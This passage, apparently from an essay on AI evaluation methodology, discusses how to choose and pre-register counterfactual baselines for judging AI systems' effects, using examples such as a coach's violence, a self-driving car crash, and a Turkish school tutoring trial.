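Using several baselines doesn't help if an analyst who has already seen the results leaves out the baselines that give inconvenient ones. The simplest protection is to state the baseline in advance. If the Burning Glass Institute had announced, before ChatGPT appeared, which years it would use to project white-collar jobs, nobody could have suspected it of choosing those years to get a particular result.

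Contracts can also set the baseline for individual systems. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the side effects of AI agents, such as payments and database changes. The contract specifies in advance what counts as doing nothing and which outside systems matter. Even when a baseline is set in advance, someone who expects AI to do well can choose one that is easy to beat, so it is better if people with opposing expectations agree on it.

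Researchers must also be able to estimate welfare under the baseline. They can do this easily if the baseline is a tutor that teachers have built and tried in a classroom. For a country that never had AI, they can estimate welfare for the first few years at best, and for a world with perfectly coordinated developers, they can do so only in a model. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions another usable baseline, proposed in 2021, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed its decisions to a human. Testers could make that comparison for many tasks.

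The baseline should not change with each release either. But a fixed baseline gets harder to estimate over time, so an auditor could update it on dates announced in advance and keep publishing the total change since the original baseline.

Finally, the party being judged should not set the baseline. In an example from Norcross, which Eggleston accepts, the basketball coach Bobby Knight, who was famous for his temper, chokes someone who has annoyed him. Had he not choked her, he would have attacked her even more violently. If the baseline is whatever he would have done otherwise, he has benefited her, and the more violent his alternatives are, the more of his attacks count as benefits. A company makes the same argument when it defends a risky chatbot by saying that it would otherwise have released a worse one.

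A company can also set the baseline by limiting the system's options. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer assumed that drivers need ten seconds to react, so with the crash eight seconds away, the software allowed the car only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the other car. Bob is better off than if his car had hit the other one, but he says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. Whether he is right depends on his driving, and the manufacturer shouldn't be able to settle the question by leaving the alert out of the software.

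More than one baseline can pass all these tests, and the verdict can depend on which one is used. In the Turkish school trial, the textbook group and the guarded-tutor group both pass as baselines. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did better in practice than the textbook group but worse than the guarded-tutor group.
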